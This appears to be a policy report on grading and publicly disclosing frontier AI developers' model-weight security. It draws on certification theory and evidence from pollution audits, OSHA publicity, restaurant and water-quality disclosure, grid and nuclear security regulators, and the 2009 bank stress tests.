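Suppose two of five developers are at SL2 and three are at SL3, and the public knows these totals but not which developer is at which level. A reader picks one developer at random and looks up its level. Information theory measures what the reader learns in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average number of bits is the sum of −*p* × log₂(*p*) over the possible levels, where *p* is the probability of each level.

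- **SL5, pass or fail.** Every developer fails, so the only result has a probability of 1. The reader learns −1 × log₂(1) = 0 bits about which developer is better protected.
- **Graded result.** SL2 has a probability of 0.4 and SL3 has a probability of 0.6. The reader learns −0.4 × log₂(0.4) − 0.6 × log₂(0.6) = 0.53 + 0.44, or about 0.97 bits.

The full list of grades gives more information, log₂(10) or about 3.3 bits, because it identifies which of the ten possible pairs of developers is at SL2.

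A pass-or-fail test set at SL3 would also give 0.97 bits, so the gain comes from putting a dividing line where developers differ. With a scale, the certifier doesn't have to guess beforehand where they will differ.

The public still learns something about the overall level of security when every developer fails SL5. Someone who thought it equally likely that all five developers met SL5 or that none did would gain one bit from learning that none did, while someone already 90 per cent sure that none did would gain only 0.15 bits. After the press reports and Anthropic's own statements of 2026, many readers would be close to 90 per cent sure, and they would learn even less from the same announcement a year later.

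But bits measure how much uncertainty a result removes, not how much the result matters. A reader who sees only a list of SL2 and SL3 grades could miss that a determined state could steal from any of the five developers, so a certifier should publish both the level each developer has reached and the level its models require.

### Grades as a reason to invest

A certificate gives a developer a reason to improve only if the next grade is worth more than it costs to reach. Suppose that moving from SL2 to SL3 would cost $50 million and the higher grade would bring in contracts worth $80 million. A developer in a graded scheme would do the work. If the scheme offered only SL5, the same $50 million would leave the developer's published result at "fail", so the scheme would give it no reason to spend the money, although it might still do so for fear of theft.

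Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost so much, by Nevo's estimate, that an SL5 certificate would have to be extremely valuable to change any developer's plans. A grade that developers cannot reach does not change what they do, however prestigious it is.

Adding SL3 and SL4 to the scale solves only part of this problem. The three developers already at SL3 would get no further reward until they reached SL4, which could take years. The certifier could recognise steps on the way, such as installing the hardware that limits outgoing data, but it would be safer to do this in a progress report, separate from the grade. A half-finished SL4 system may be no harder for a state to break into than an SL3 one, and customers might read "SL3.5" as partial protection.

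Rivalry can also make a grade valuable. *Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who care mainly about their rank in class. In the model, broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate these students better than exact scores, and when abilities differ widely, the best absolute grading scheme always uses broad grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen attribute this effect to competition for a limited number of good grades. Developers that care about being seen as the safest might likewise work hard to reach SL4 first, but only if they think SL4 is possible.

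### Where frontier developers do not fit the models

These models have so many sellers that no single one can change what buyers believe about the rest. With only five developers, each one's decision can affect how buyers see the others. If four published SL3 certificates, the fifth would look worse. But five companies can also agree not to seek certification much more easily than five hundred can, and their customers would then have no certificates to compare.

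The models also assume that buyers care about quality because they will use the product themselves. Since a theft of weights mostly harms outsiders, a business customer may go on buying from a developer that publishes nothing. The developer then loses no business by staying silent, and the unravelling never starts. This is probably the most damaging mismatch between the theory and model weights. A government could correct it with a purchasing rule like "C2 by '92", or by making the assessment compulsory.

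Compulsory assessment would remove the main reasons for hiding rejections and keeping grades coarse, because developers could no longer refuse to be assessed. Farhi and colleagues argue that certifiers keep rejections private because sellers choose their certifiers, whoever pays the fee. College entrance tests were an exception for a long time and showed colleges a student's earlier attempts, probably because colleges decide which tests to accept. A government that chose the assessor could similarly insist on seeing every failed attempt.

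A developer that can't refuse an assessment can still be unhelpful, and it has more reason to be if the results will be public. Goldstein and Leitner cite earlier research in which disclosure makes it harder for a regulator to collect information from banks. A regulator might therefore get franker answers from developers by publishing only the grade and keeping the detailed findings confidential.

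The regulator would also have to decide how much to reveal about the test itself. Leitner and Williams found in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game a test if they know exactly how it works, but that if the test is secret, they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. An assessor of weight security could publish the requirements but keep secret which attacks it plans to try. Developers would then know what to build, but couldn't prepare only for the attacks on the assessor's list.

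## Experiments and field studies on reporting and publishing failures

Economists can use models to suggest when an auditor will report too favorably on a client, or when publishing a failure will push companies to improve. Researchers have looked for both effects among factories, workplaces, restaurants and water suppliers. None of the studies below involved AI developers or an industry in which every company had failed, though the Indian factories in the first study came closest to universal failure.

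### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

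Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
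- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know this could happen, so the researchers could see what auditors had been hiding in ordinary audits. The figures below are approximate.

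| Readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Under the old rules, auditors had reported only 7 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) as over the limit, while re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to avoid a penalty but not so low as to look suspicious.

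Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more failures under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives, not just from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limits was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 per cent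 when it was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false passes. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

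### What a pass is worth when most clients fail

Suppose an auditor passes all of its 100 clients. If 95 of them comply, only five passes are false, and people who rely on a pass will seldom be misled. If only ten comply, 90 passes are false. The same leniency therefore does far more damage in an industry where few firms comply.

Gujarat was in between. Under the old rules, at least a third of all passes there were false, as were more than half of the passes for particulates. Any SL4 certificate issued to a frontier developer in late 2026 would probably have been false.

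An honest auditor also loses more clients when failure is common. If clients leave after a bad report, the auditor loses five of its 100 clients in the first industry and 90 in the second. Paying auditors from a common pool removes most of this pressure, because a client can't dismiss the auditor or withhold its pay. The Gujarat results therefore support the pooled or government funding that Anthropic says it would prefer for its evaluators.

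With only five developers, re-checking a random fifth of them would mean re-checking one. A certifier could instead have a second team re-check a fifth of the requirements at every developer, or 12 of 60. This would work well for requirements that both teams can measure the same way, such as how fast data can leave the secure network. It would be poorly suited to judging whether the whole system would withstand a top-priority state operation, because the teams would have no measurements to compare.

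Assigning assessors at random would be even harder. Few people are qualified, they would need months to learn a developer's systems, and the developer would have to show its most sensitive defences to a firm it hadn't chosen. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

The certifier could also watch for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, who reported plants as just meeting the standard. If every developer's own assessor finds that the developer only just reached SL3, someone independent should check the results.

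The Gujarat result depends partly on the regulator, which already had a record of punishing plants and had disconnected utilities at about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Truthful reports on AI developers might change very little if they went to an agency that never acted on them. However, the audits went to the regulator and not to the public, so the dirtiest factories cleaned up without any publicity.

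### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a policy requiring its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who then ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

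Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used a regression discontinuity design, with OSHA's cutoff for publicising fines as a substitute for random assignment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. If inspectors later find fewer violations around the employer with the larger fine, publicity is the most likely reason.

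An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), draws on a database of roughly 150,000 inspections, but its main estimates use only workplaces near an employer whose fine was close to the cutoff. A press release reduced violations by 73 per cent at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, from an average of about 2.4 to 0.6. The improvement lasted for at least three years. Violations at workplaces in other sectors didn't change. Inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital were also 47 per cent less common where the fine had passed the cutoff.

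According to the published article, one press release has the same effect as 210 extra inspections. The draft's figure was at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within five kilometres, while the higher figure seems to include those up to 50 kilometres away. The exact number is therefore less reliable than the direction of the effect.

Employers seem to have worried about how their workers would react. In the draft, compliance improved only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, notes in a summary of the research that unions and local news have declined, so the same policy might achieve less today.

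The union result is weaker evidence than the main one, because strongly unionised areas differ from others in many ways. A more serious limitation for a certifier is that only about 1 per cent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff. OSHA was exposing unusually bad employers, and others could avoid publicity by being no worse than most. Johnson's study can't show what would have happened if OSHA had issued a press release about every workplace.

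### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, on cards for display in the window. Before that, only about a quarter of restaurants had hygiene good enough for an A, so most could realistically improve.

The best-known study of the cards, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. It found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and 20 per cent fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Jin and Leslie argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in illness, so the restaurants themselves must have become safer.

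Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that fall in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data, added illnesses that the law requires to be reported, and improved the method, and the effect on illness no longer held up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. If an outbreak raises hospital admissions before a policy starts and then fades, people can mistake the recovery for an effect of the policy.

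Their challenge concerns illness, so the cards may still have raised inspection scores. But a better score is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in hospital cases, because an inspector who knows that a restaurant is one point short of an A may be inclined to award that point.

This problem would be worse for anyone evaluating a scheme for model weights. Researchers could go back and count hospital patients, and the counts cast doubt on an apparent success. But thefts of frontier weights are rare, and a competent thief would try to leave no trace, so a certifier might see every developer's grade improve for years without any independent way to tell whether the weights had become harder to steal.

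### Water suppliers whose customers could not leave

Water suppliers are a better comparison than restaurants for AI companies whose customers don't punish weak security. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C grade in the window, but people with a bad water supplier usually have to move house to get another one.

A 1996 US law required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of drinking water rules. The smallest suppliers only had to provide it on request. Those serving more than 500 people had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more had to mail it to customers. The first reports covered 1998.

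Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing changes in violations at large suppliers, which had to mail the report, with changes at smaller ones, which didn't. Before the rule, a large supplier broke the regulations about once every two years. Mailing the report reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the researchers' summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*.

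The main weakness was that all the suppliers came from one state, with too few in each size group to separate the effects of mailing, publishing and posting online. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) later addressed this weakness with a national study of 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. It matched suppliers just large enough to be covered by each rule, and larger ones, with similar suppliers below the size threshold, and compared how their violations changed.

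Having to publish a report reduced health violations by about 33 per cent, and the effect lasted throughout the four years observed. In the main comparison, mailing the report made no clear further difference. But the effect disappeared when suppliers serving more than 10,000 people were left out and size was accounted for in more detail, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. The official data were also incomplete, because states had correctly reported only about three-quarters of health violations.

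It is still unclear why a monopoly would respond. Customers can switch to bottled water, but this would barely reduce a supplier's sales because drinking water is a tiny part of them. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier suspected political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to tell the state about violations. The national study found no clear difference between rich and poor areas or between Democratic and Republican ones. Baker and colleagues took this as evidence against political pressure and thought it more likely that preparing the reports had led suppliers to improve how they worked.

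If they are right, a developer might improve its security because it had to compile an honest yearly account of its failures, even if no customer ever read it. But the water suppliers mostly knew how to solve their problem. A supplier had a health violation in only about 7 per cent of years, and it could buy equipment to treat bacteria. An AI developer may need a secure chip that nobody makes, and writing a report won't produce one.

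### Gaming the measure

Earlier research cited by Baker and colleagues found that some water suppliers also sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations. Those earlier researchers had to spend a year collecting paper files from regional offices in Massachusetts, because a national list of violations couldn't show this practice.

For example, suppose a rule allows at most 5 per cent of samples to contain bacteria, and a supplier fails because it finds them in 3 out of 50, or 6 per cent. If it takes another 20 samples from taps it knows to be clean, it has 3 out of 70, or 4.3 per cent, and passes even though the water hasn't changed.

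Customers seem to worry more about bacteria than about chlorine by-products, so a supplier could also add more chlorine to kill more bacteria, even though this creates more by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for a rise in by-product violations and found none. However, such violations were rare. Some by-products of other disinfection methods also had no legal limit until 2002, so suppliers could have switched to those methods without the change showing in the data.

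Gujarat's factories knew when the auditor was coming, so they could also switch on their pollution controls just for that day. Or they could file no report, as about 30 per cent of plants did in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file, despite the threat of closure. AI developers would face no penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme.

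A grade can distort behaviour even when nobody cheats. Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that graded health insurers might pursue the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal for them. Similarly, a developer protecting model weights might spend heavily on the defences that count towards SL3 and neglect contractors' access because the checklist hardly covers it.

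A developer could cheat by cutting the number of employees with access shortly before an assessment and restoring it afterwards. Unannounced visits and a full year of access logs would expose this.

### Naming developers when all of them fail

Publicity influenced OSHA's employers partly because they hadn't known about the agency's policy. OSHA hadn't announced it, and many managers would have learned that they risked being publicised from an article about a nearby employer. The few frontier developers already know that journalists write about their security, so they might learn little from one more report.

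When every company fails, each one also has an excuse. Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer met the standard was useful, but any developer on a list of failures could say the same. Employers above OSHA's cutoff didn't have this excuse, because nearly all of their competitors had stayed below it.

The Gujarat results suggest that pressure can still work when failure is common, if penalties depend on how badly a company fails. Many plants exceeded the limits. The dirtiest ones cut their pollution because the regulator punished them hardest, but hardly any more readings came within the limits. Naming the AI developer with the weakest protection out of five might persuade it to catch up with the fourth-best. That could be worthwhile, but the other four would feel no pressure to reach SL4.

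The effect of publishing the list would also depend on who reads it. The water studies offer only limited encouragement that publication would work on companies whose customers can't or won't punish them. Employees are a more promising audience, since developers compete for skilled researchers and OSHA's publicity seems to have worked through workers. But better security may reduce AI researchers' access to the weights, whereas factory workers benefit directly from a guardrail. Some researchers would demand stronger protection anyway, and others might resist it. A government that buys AI services or can fine developers would be a more dependable audience than customers or employees.

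Leaving aside whether the details would help an attacker, a certifier that publishes failures should concentrate on those a developer could have avoided. If it lists every developer that has not reached SL4, all of them will be on the list and none will have a way off it. It could instead list companies that promised to halve the number of employees with access by June and did not. Only companies that broke that promise would be listed, and they could get off the list by making the promised cut.

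## What security regulators publish and what they withhold

OSHA could name dangerous employers without putting their workers at greater risk, but a certifier of weight security that describes a developer's missing defences might help thieves as well as customers. US regulators of power grids and nuclear plants have argued over this problem for about two decades, and bank regulators faced a version of it in 2009.

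### Four layers of publication

A certifier that decides to publish a failure must also decide how much to disclose. The table lists four layers of information, each usually more useful to an attacker than the one above it.

| Layer | What a certifier might publish about a developer |
|---|---|
| That an assessment took place | Assessors checked the developer against SL4 in March |
| The level reached | It met SL3 |
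| The areas that failed | It fell short on outgoing data and on checks of suppliers |
| The technical findings | One administrator's account can switch off the data limit without setting off an alarm |

FedRAMP's public marketplace shows only a service's status, while SOC 2 auditors report individual failed tests to a restricted readership. The December 2026 press report on OpenAI and Anthropic gave a security level but did not identify any failed areas.

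Whether to name a developer and when to do so are separate choices. A certifier can publish a technical finding without naming the developer, or wait to name the developer until it has fixed the fault. The grid regulators published findings without names for years, then considered naming companies after they had fixed the faults.

### The power grid: details without names, then neither

NERC can fine a power company that breaks its cybersecurity standards. It files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the fine takes effect a month later unless the company or FERC asks for a review. The notice typically describes what the company did wrong, what weaknesses resulted and how the company repaired them.

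From July 2010, NERC removed company names from these notices before publishing them. FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) records a single exception, a federal power agency whose identity mattered to the case because it disputed FERC's authority to fine it. FERC had argued that naming a vulnerable company could help attackers target it, but had expected names to be withheld only in limited situations. Instead, NERC withheld nearly every name, and for eight years nobody asked FERC for one.

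The first such request under the Freedom of Information Act came in 2018, and an unprecedented number followed. For each one, FERC's staff had to judge whether releasing the name, on top of the details already public, would help somebody plan an attack. They released a few names. Their example of a harmless case was a breach of a retired administrative rule about keeping detailed logs.

The requests showed that the format was weak because NERC had published sensitive details and relied on withholding the name to make them safe. A single employee or contractor could undo that protection by revealing the name, or a reader might work it out from a minor detail in the notice.

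In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed that each penalty notice have a public cover letter naming the company, the standard it had broken and the size of the fine, but not the specific requirement within that standard. The rest of the notice would be confidential, and NERC would file it only after the company had repaired the fault. The staffs accepted that hackers might probe the named companies more often or send their employees more fraudulent emails, but thought the letter would contain too little detail to show an attacker which weakness to target.

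The IRC (2019), a council that represents grid operators, wanted the letters to contain less. It asked NERC to leave out the standard violated, exempt minor violations and withhold a company's name until it had exhausted its appeals. It also wanted companies to be able to request anonymity in unusual circumstances. The point about appeals is a good one for any certifier, since a company that wins its appeal can't easily undo the publicity.

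A year later the staffs reversed their position and recommended withholding even the redacted notices from the public, because identifying violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen called this "a complete 180", Utility Dive reported. The people who had asked for names therefore lost even the filings they could read until 2020, which described what had gone wrong without naming the company.

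The danger of naming a company doesn't by itself explain why the anonymous accounts also had to be withheld. The most likely reason is that readers could have matched any name released later to an account already published. But the 2019 proposal had dealt with that problem by withholding the details, and it covered only faults that companies had already fixed, so the case for withholding more was fairly weak.

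Removing names would protect AI developers even less, because a reader could identify one of five frontier developers from the type of chip it uses or the number of its data centres. The 2019 format, which gives a name and very little detail, would suit AI developers better.

### Nuclear plants: from a public report card to a summary

Before September 2001, anyone could look up the security violations at an American nuclear plant and compare them with those at another, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008). The commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, grades problems by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high significance). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, notes in its comments to the agency (UCS, 2008) that in 2002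 the public could see a yellow security finding against the Vermont Yankee plant.

After the attacks of 11 September, the NRC first decided to withhold information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit. It later broadened the test to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in an attack. The new test covers much more, since almost any fact about a guard force might be of some use. In August 2004 the agency withdrew all its security results.

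NRC chairman Nils Diaz said that the commissioners had "deliberated for many months" over how to balance openness against the risk of misuse (NRC, 2004). Tracy (2004), who ran the agency's nuclear security division, told Public Citizen that in hindsight much of what the NRC had routinely published could help an attacker. Yet the NRC left its older results online. Tracy explained that the data was old and that plants had since corrected the faults, so the information was less useful to an adversary.

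UCS made nearly the same argument for publishing new results, saying that inspection findings describe weaknesses the plant has already fixed. It added that secrecy protected the worst performers from investors, who used to mark companies down when their ratings fell. It also suspected that the NRC wanted to avoid bad press as it resumed its mock attacks on plants, but offered no direct evidence.

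A better documented complaint is that companies applied the secrecy inconsistently. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked plant operators five questions about whether their guards were paying attention. Exelon's answers were all public and the Tennessee Valley Authority's were all secret, including the covering letter, so one of the two had presumably misjudged what was sensitive.

The agency has restored some information since then. In 2006 it began to release the cover letters of security inspection reports, which indicate whether inspectors found a problem and confirm that the plant has corrected or compensated for it. The letters don't describe the problem, because the NRC (2006) thought that doing so could harm the plant's security. The same rule still applies, according to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*. A public table also shows whether a plant's security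 findings are green or worse, but not whether a worse finding is white or red.

### What the public learns about mock attacks

Every three years, the NRC tests each plant with a mock assault called a force-on-force exercise. Inspectors study the site and design attacks around its likely weak points, with help from members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards defends the plant with simulated weapons while another provides its actual security.

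The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 such inspections in 2025, including one at a nuclear fuel facility. Of the 33 exercises in those inspections, the agency rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the attackers destroyed part of what they needed to, but the defenders kept them from destroying all of it.

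The NRC doesn't name the sites with ineffective exercises, and puts the details in a separate enclosure that the public can't read. It does name the River Bend plant, but only for a late inspection. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, had complained about such gaps years earlier, asking what a resident worried about the Indian Point plant could learn from a report that didn't name it (POGO, 2008).

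The plant ratings don't fill this gap. Every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025 led to a green finding, so the public table doesn't show these failures. A plant whose guards failed a mock attack can look the same there as one with a minor paperwork fault. A certifier of AI developers would create the same problem if its levels were so broad that a serious failure didn't change a developer's published level.

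Industry-wide totals are more useful. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, so Congress can see where plants are struggling, but an attacker can't tell which plants had the findings. Totals protect individual plants because there are dozens of them. If there were only five developers and all of them had failed, a total would reveal that each one had failed.

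Plants failed an earlier version of the test more often. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and mock attackers achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of those tested (47 per cent), even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the embarrassed industry then pressed the NRC to end the programme, and that the NRC did so that summer. Staff who objected leaked their concerns to the press, and the agency had to bring the tests back.

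Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the NRC for decades, but he says security has improved a great deal. He puts the current failure rate at about 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year. Much of that improvement came while the public couldn't see which plants had failed. The NRC doesn't have to rely on public embarrassment, because it can order a plant to fix its defences or shut down. A voluntary certifier can't do that, and publicity is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer.

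Secrecy makes it easier to weaken a test. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to let plant owners run more of the exercises, and after the 2026–2028 cycle the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise run by the owner. A reader who sees only yearly totals might mistake a run of good results for better security when the companies had instead begun to test themselves.

### The bank stress test of 2009

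In early 2009 investors feared that large American banks were hiding enormous losses, and they couldn't tell which were in the most trouble. Regulators examined the 19 largest banks over about ten weeks. They estimated how much each bank would lose in a recession worse than forecasters expected, and how much more capital it would need to keep lending.

On 7 May the Federal Reserve (2009) and two other regulators published the stress test results for each bank. Nine had enough capital and ten fell short, by about $75 billion in total. The results showed that Bank of America needed another $33.9 billion and Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, as Accounting Today's *Banks Survive Financial Stress Tests* reported. The regulators had explained their method two weeks earlier, which made it harder to accuse them of choosing it to suit the results.

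Each bank that fell short had 30 days to submit a plan and six months to raise the money. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2009) said the Treasury had also firmly committed to supplying capital to any bank that couldn't find private investors. A depositor who read that a bank was short of capital therefore knew where the money would come from.

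The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that, by the 9 November deadline, nine of the ten companies had met their targets and the group had added more than $77 billion of the main kind of capital. GMAC, a car-finance company, missed its target and received $3.8 billion from the government's rescue programme for the car industry. The Treasury closed the fund it had set up for the stress test without investing any money from it.

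GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) found that bankers, credit rating agencies and regulators thought publishing the test results had strengthened confidence, though most of them had taken part in the exercise. The banks' losses in 2009 were also generally lower than the test had assumed, so publication can't explain all of the increase in confidence. Some observers cited by GAO warned that publishing such results without a public source of capital could start runs on the weaker banks.

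Securing model weights differs from this case in two ways. All 19 banks already exceeded the legal minimum, so the regulators were announcing the size of an extra capital buffer, whereas a developer at SL3 has no working defence against a determined state. A bank can also get new capital within six months, while secure chips and buildings take years. The nearest equivalent of the Treasury's promise would be practical help that a government commits to before the results come out, such as staff vetting or space in a protected data centre. Without such help, some developers would have no way to meet a deadline the certifier published.

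### Does disclosure speed the repair or the attack?

Software engineers have argued for years about whether to publish a flaw as soon as it is found or tell only the software's maker until a patch is ready. Supporters of immediate publication say it forces makers to hurry, while opponents say it helps attackers when everyone else is still unprotected. Researchers on this question have had large datasets to work with, unlike the grid and nuclear regulators.

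Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted data they had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that the curves didn't support the popular belief that publicity brings faster patches. But a simple plot can make private reporting look faster than it is if people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first. The evidence that publicity speeds repair is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences in how dangerous the flaws were.

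Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion intrusion detection alerts from 960 firms to compare attacks on flaws that were published immediately with attacks on flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

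The attacks also ended sooner. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers gave up because firms had put countermeasures in place faster. They don't conclude that private reporting is better. The alerts they studied recorded attempts, not successful break-ins, so an early wave against unprepared firms could still do more damage than a later one of the same size.

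The trade-off in publishing a flaw looks worse for a developer's own network than for software. Publishing a flaw in a widely used product warns thousands of firms to protect themselves, but when an assessor finds a flaw in one developer's network, the only organisation that can repair it already knows. Publishing the technical finding would put some pressure on the developer, but a certifier can apply most of that pressure by publishing only the developer's security level. Other developers with the same equipment do need a warning, and the assessor can warn them privately. FERC and NERC promised to keep sharing lessons from violations within the power industry in a similar way.

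### What a state already knows

The best argument for publishing a weight-security failure is that attackers may already know about it. A state that wants a developer's weights can probe the developer's network, recruit an employee or study the equipment the developer buys. If the state has already found the weakness, withholding the failure doesn't protect anyone from that state, and it leaves legislators, customers and everyone a stolen model could harm assuming that the weights are safe.

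However, a certifier can rarely be sure what a state has found, and the argument is much stronger for some layers than for others. Intelligence services can learn without a certifier's help that frontier developers fall short of SL4, since Anthropic has said so about itself. But an assessor with inside access may discover a faulty setting that no outsider has noticed, and publishing it would give the state new information.

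The two effects of publication compete, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a weakness carries a 10 per cent chance of theft each year until it is fixed, and fixing it would take two years.

| What the certifier publishes | Yearly chance of theft | Time to repair | Chance of theft before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2 years | 19% |
| The failed area, and the developer hurries | 11% | 18 months | 16% |
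| The failed area, but the developer can't go faster | 11% | 2 years | 21% |
| The technical finding, and the developer hurries | 20% | 18 months | 28% |

Publicly naming the area where an AI developer failed reduces the danger only if the developer can respond to the pressure, for example by giving fewer employees access to the model weights. If the developer is waiting for a chip that no company sells yet, publicity only adds risk.

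The calculation leaves out what other people might do with the information. A government that knew no developer could stop a state from stealing its weights might pay for better defences, or restrict the most dangerous models until those defences existed. A certifier could brief officials in private, as the NRC does with state governments and law enforcement. But officials can withhold bad news, and in 1998 the NRC continued its mock attacks only because its staff went to the press.

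Failures that all developers share are usually the safest to describe. If nobody makes a chip with a particular protection, a foreign intelligence service can learn that from the manufacturers' catalogues, so a certifier reveals little by saying that every developer lacks it. Announcing a failure at one developer is riskier, because a thief could learn from it which of the five to target. The certifier could publish the shared gaps immediately and withhold each individual one until that developer has repaired it.

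The certifier shouldn't wait for repairs before publishing the security level itself. FERC and NERC could propose to wait because most companies had finished their repairs before NERC filed the notice, and a nuclear plant can post extra guards while it fixes a fence. A developer might need years to reach SL4. If the certifier said nothing until then, the public would learn of the danger only after it had passed.

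Someone also has to check that the certifier withholds information for security and not to spare a client embarrassment. UCS proposed a temporary panel for the NRC, made up of people with security clearances from a public interest group, a state government, the press, congressional staff and the industry. The panel would compare the secret reports with the public ones and say whether the public version was fair. A weight-security scheme could do the same with fairly little work, because a panel covering five developers would have only a handful of reports to read each year.

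## How current AI proposals would treat a developer that fails

The FRONTIER Act, the US bill that would license private assessors of AI developers, has no special procedure for a year in which every developer fails. It makes that outcome less likely by using a comparison of a model's benefits and risks instead of a fixed security level. Under the bill, the US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general can object that a developer has blacked out too much of an assessment report. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may then read the full text and must rule within 30 days.

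### An audit of promises and an assessment of adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size. A "large frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

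Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework that includes how it protects its model weights. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

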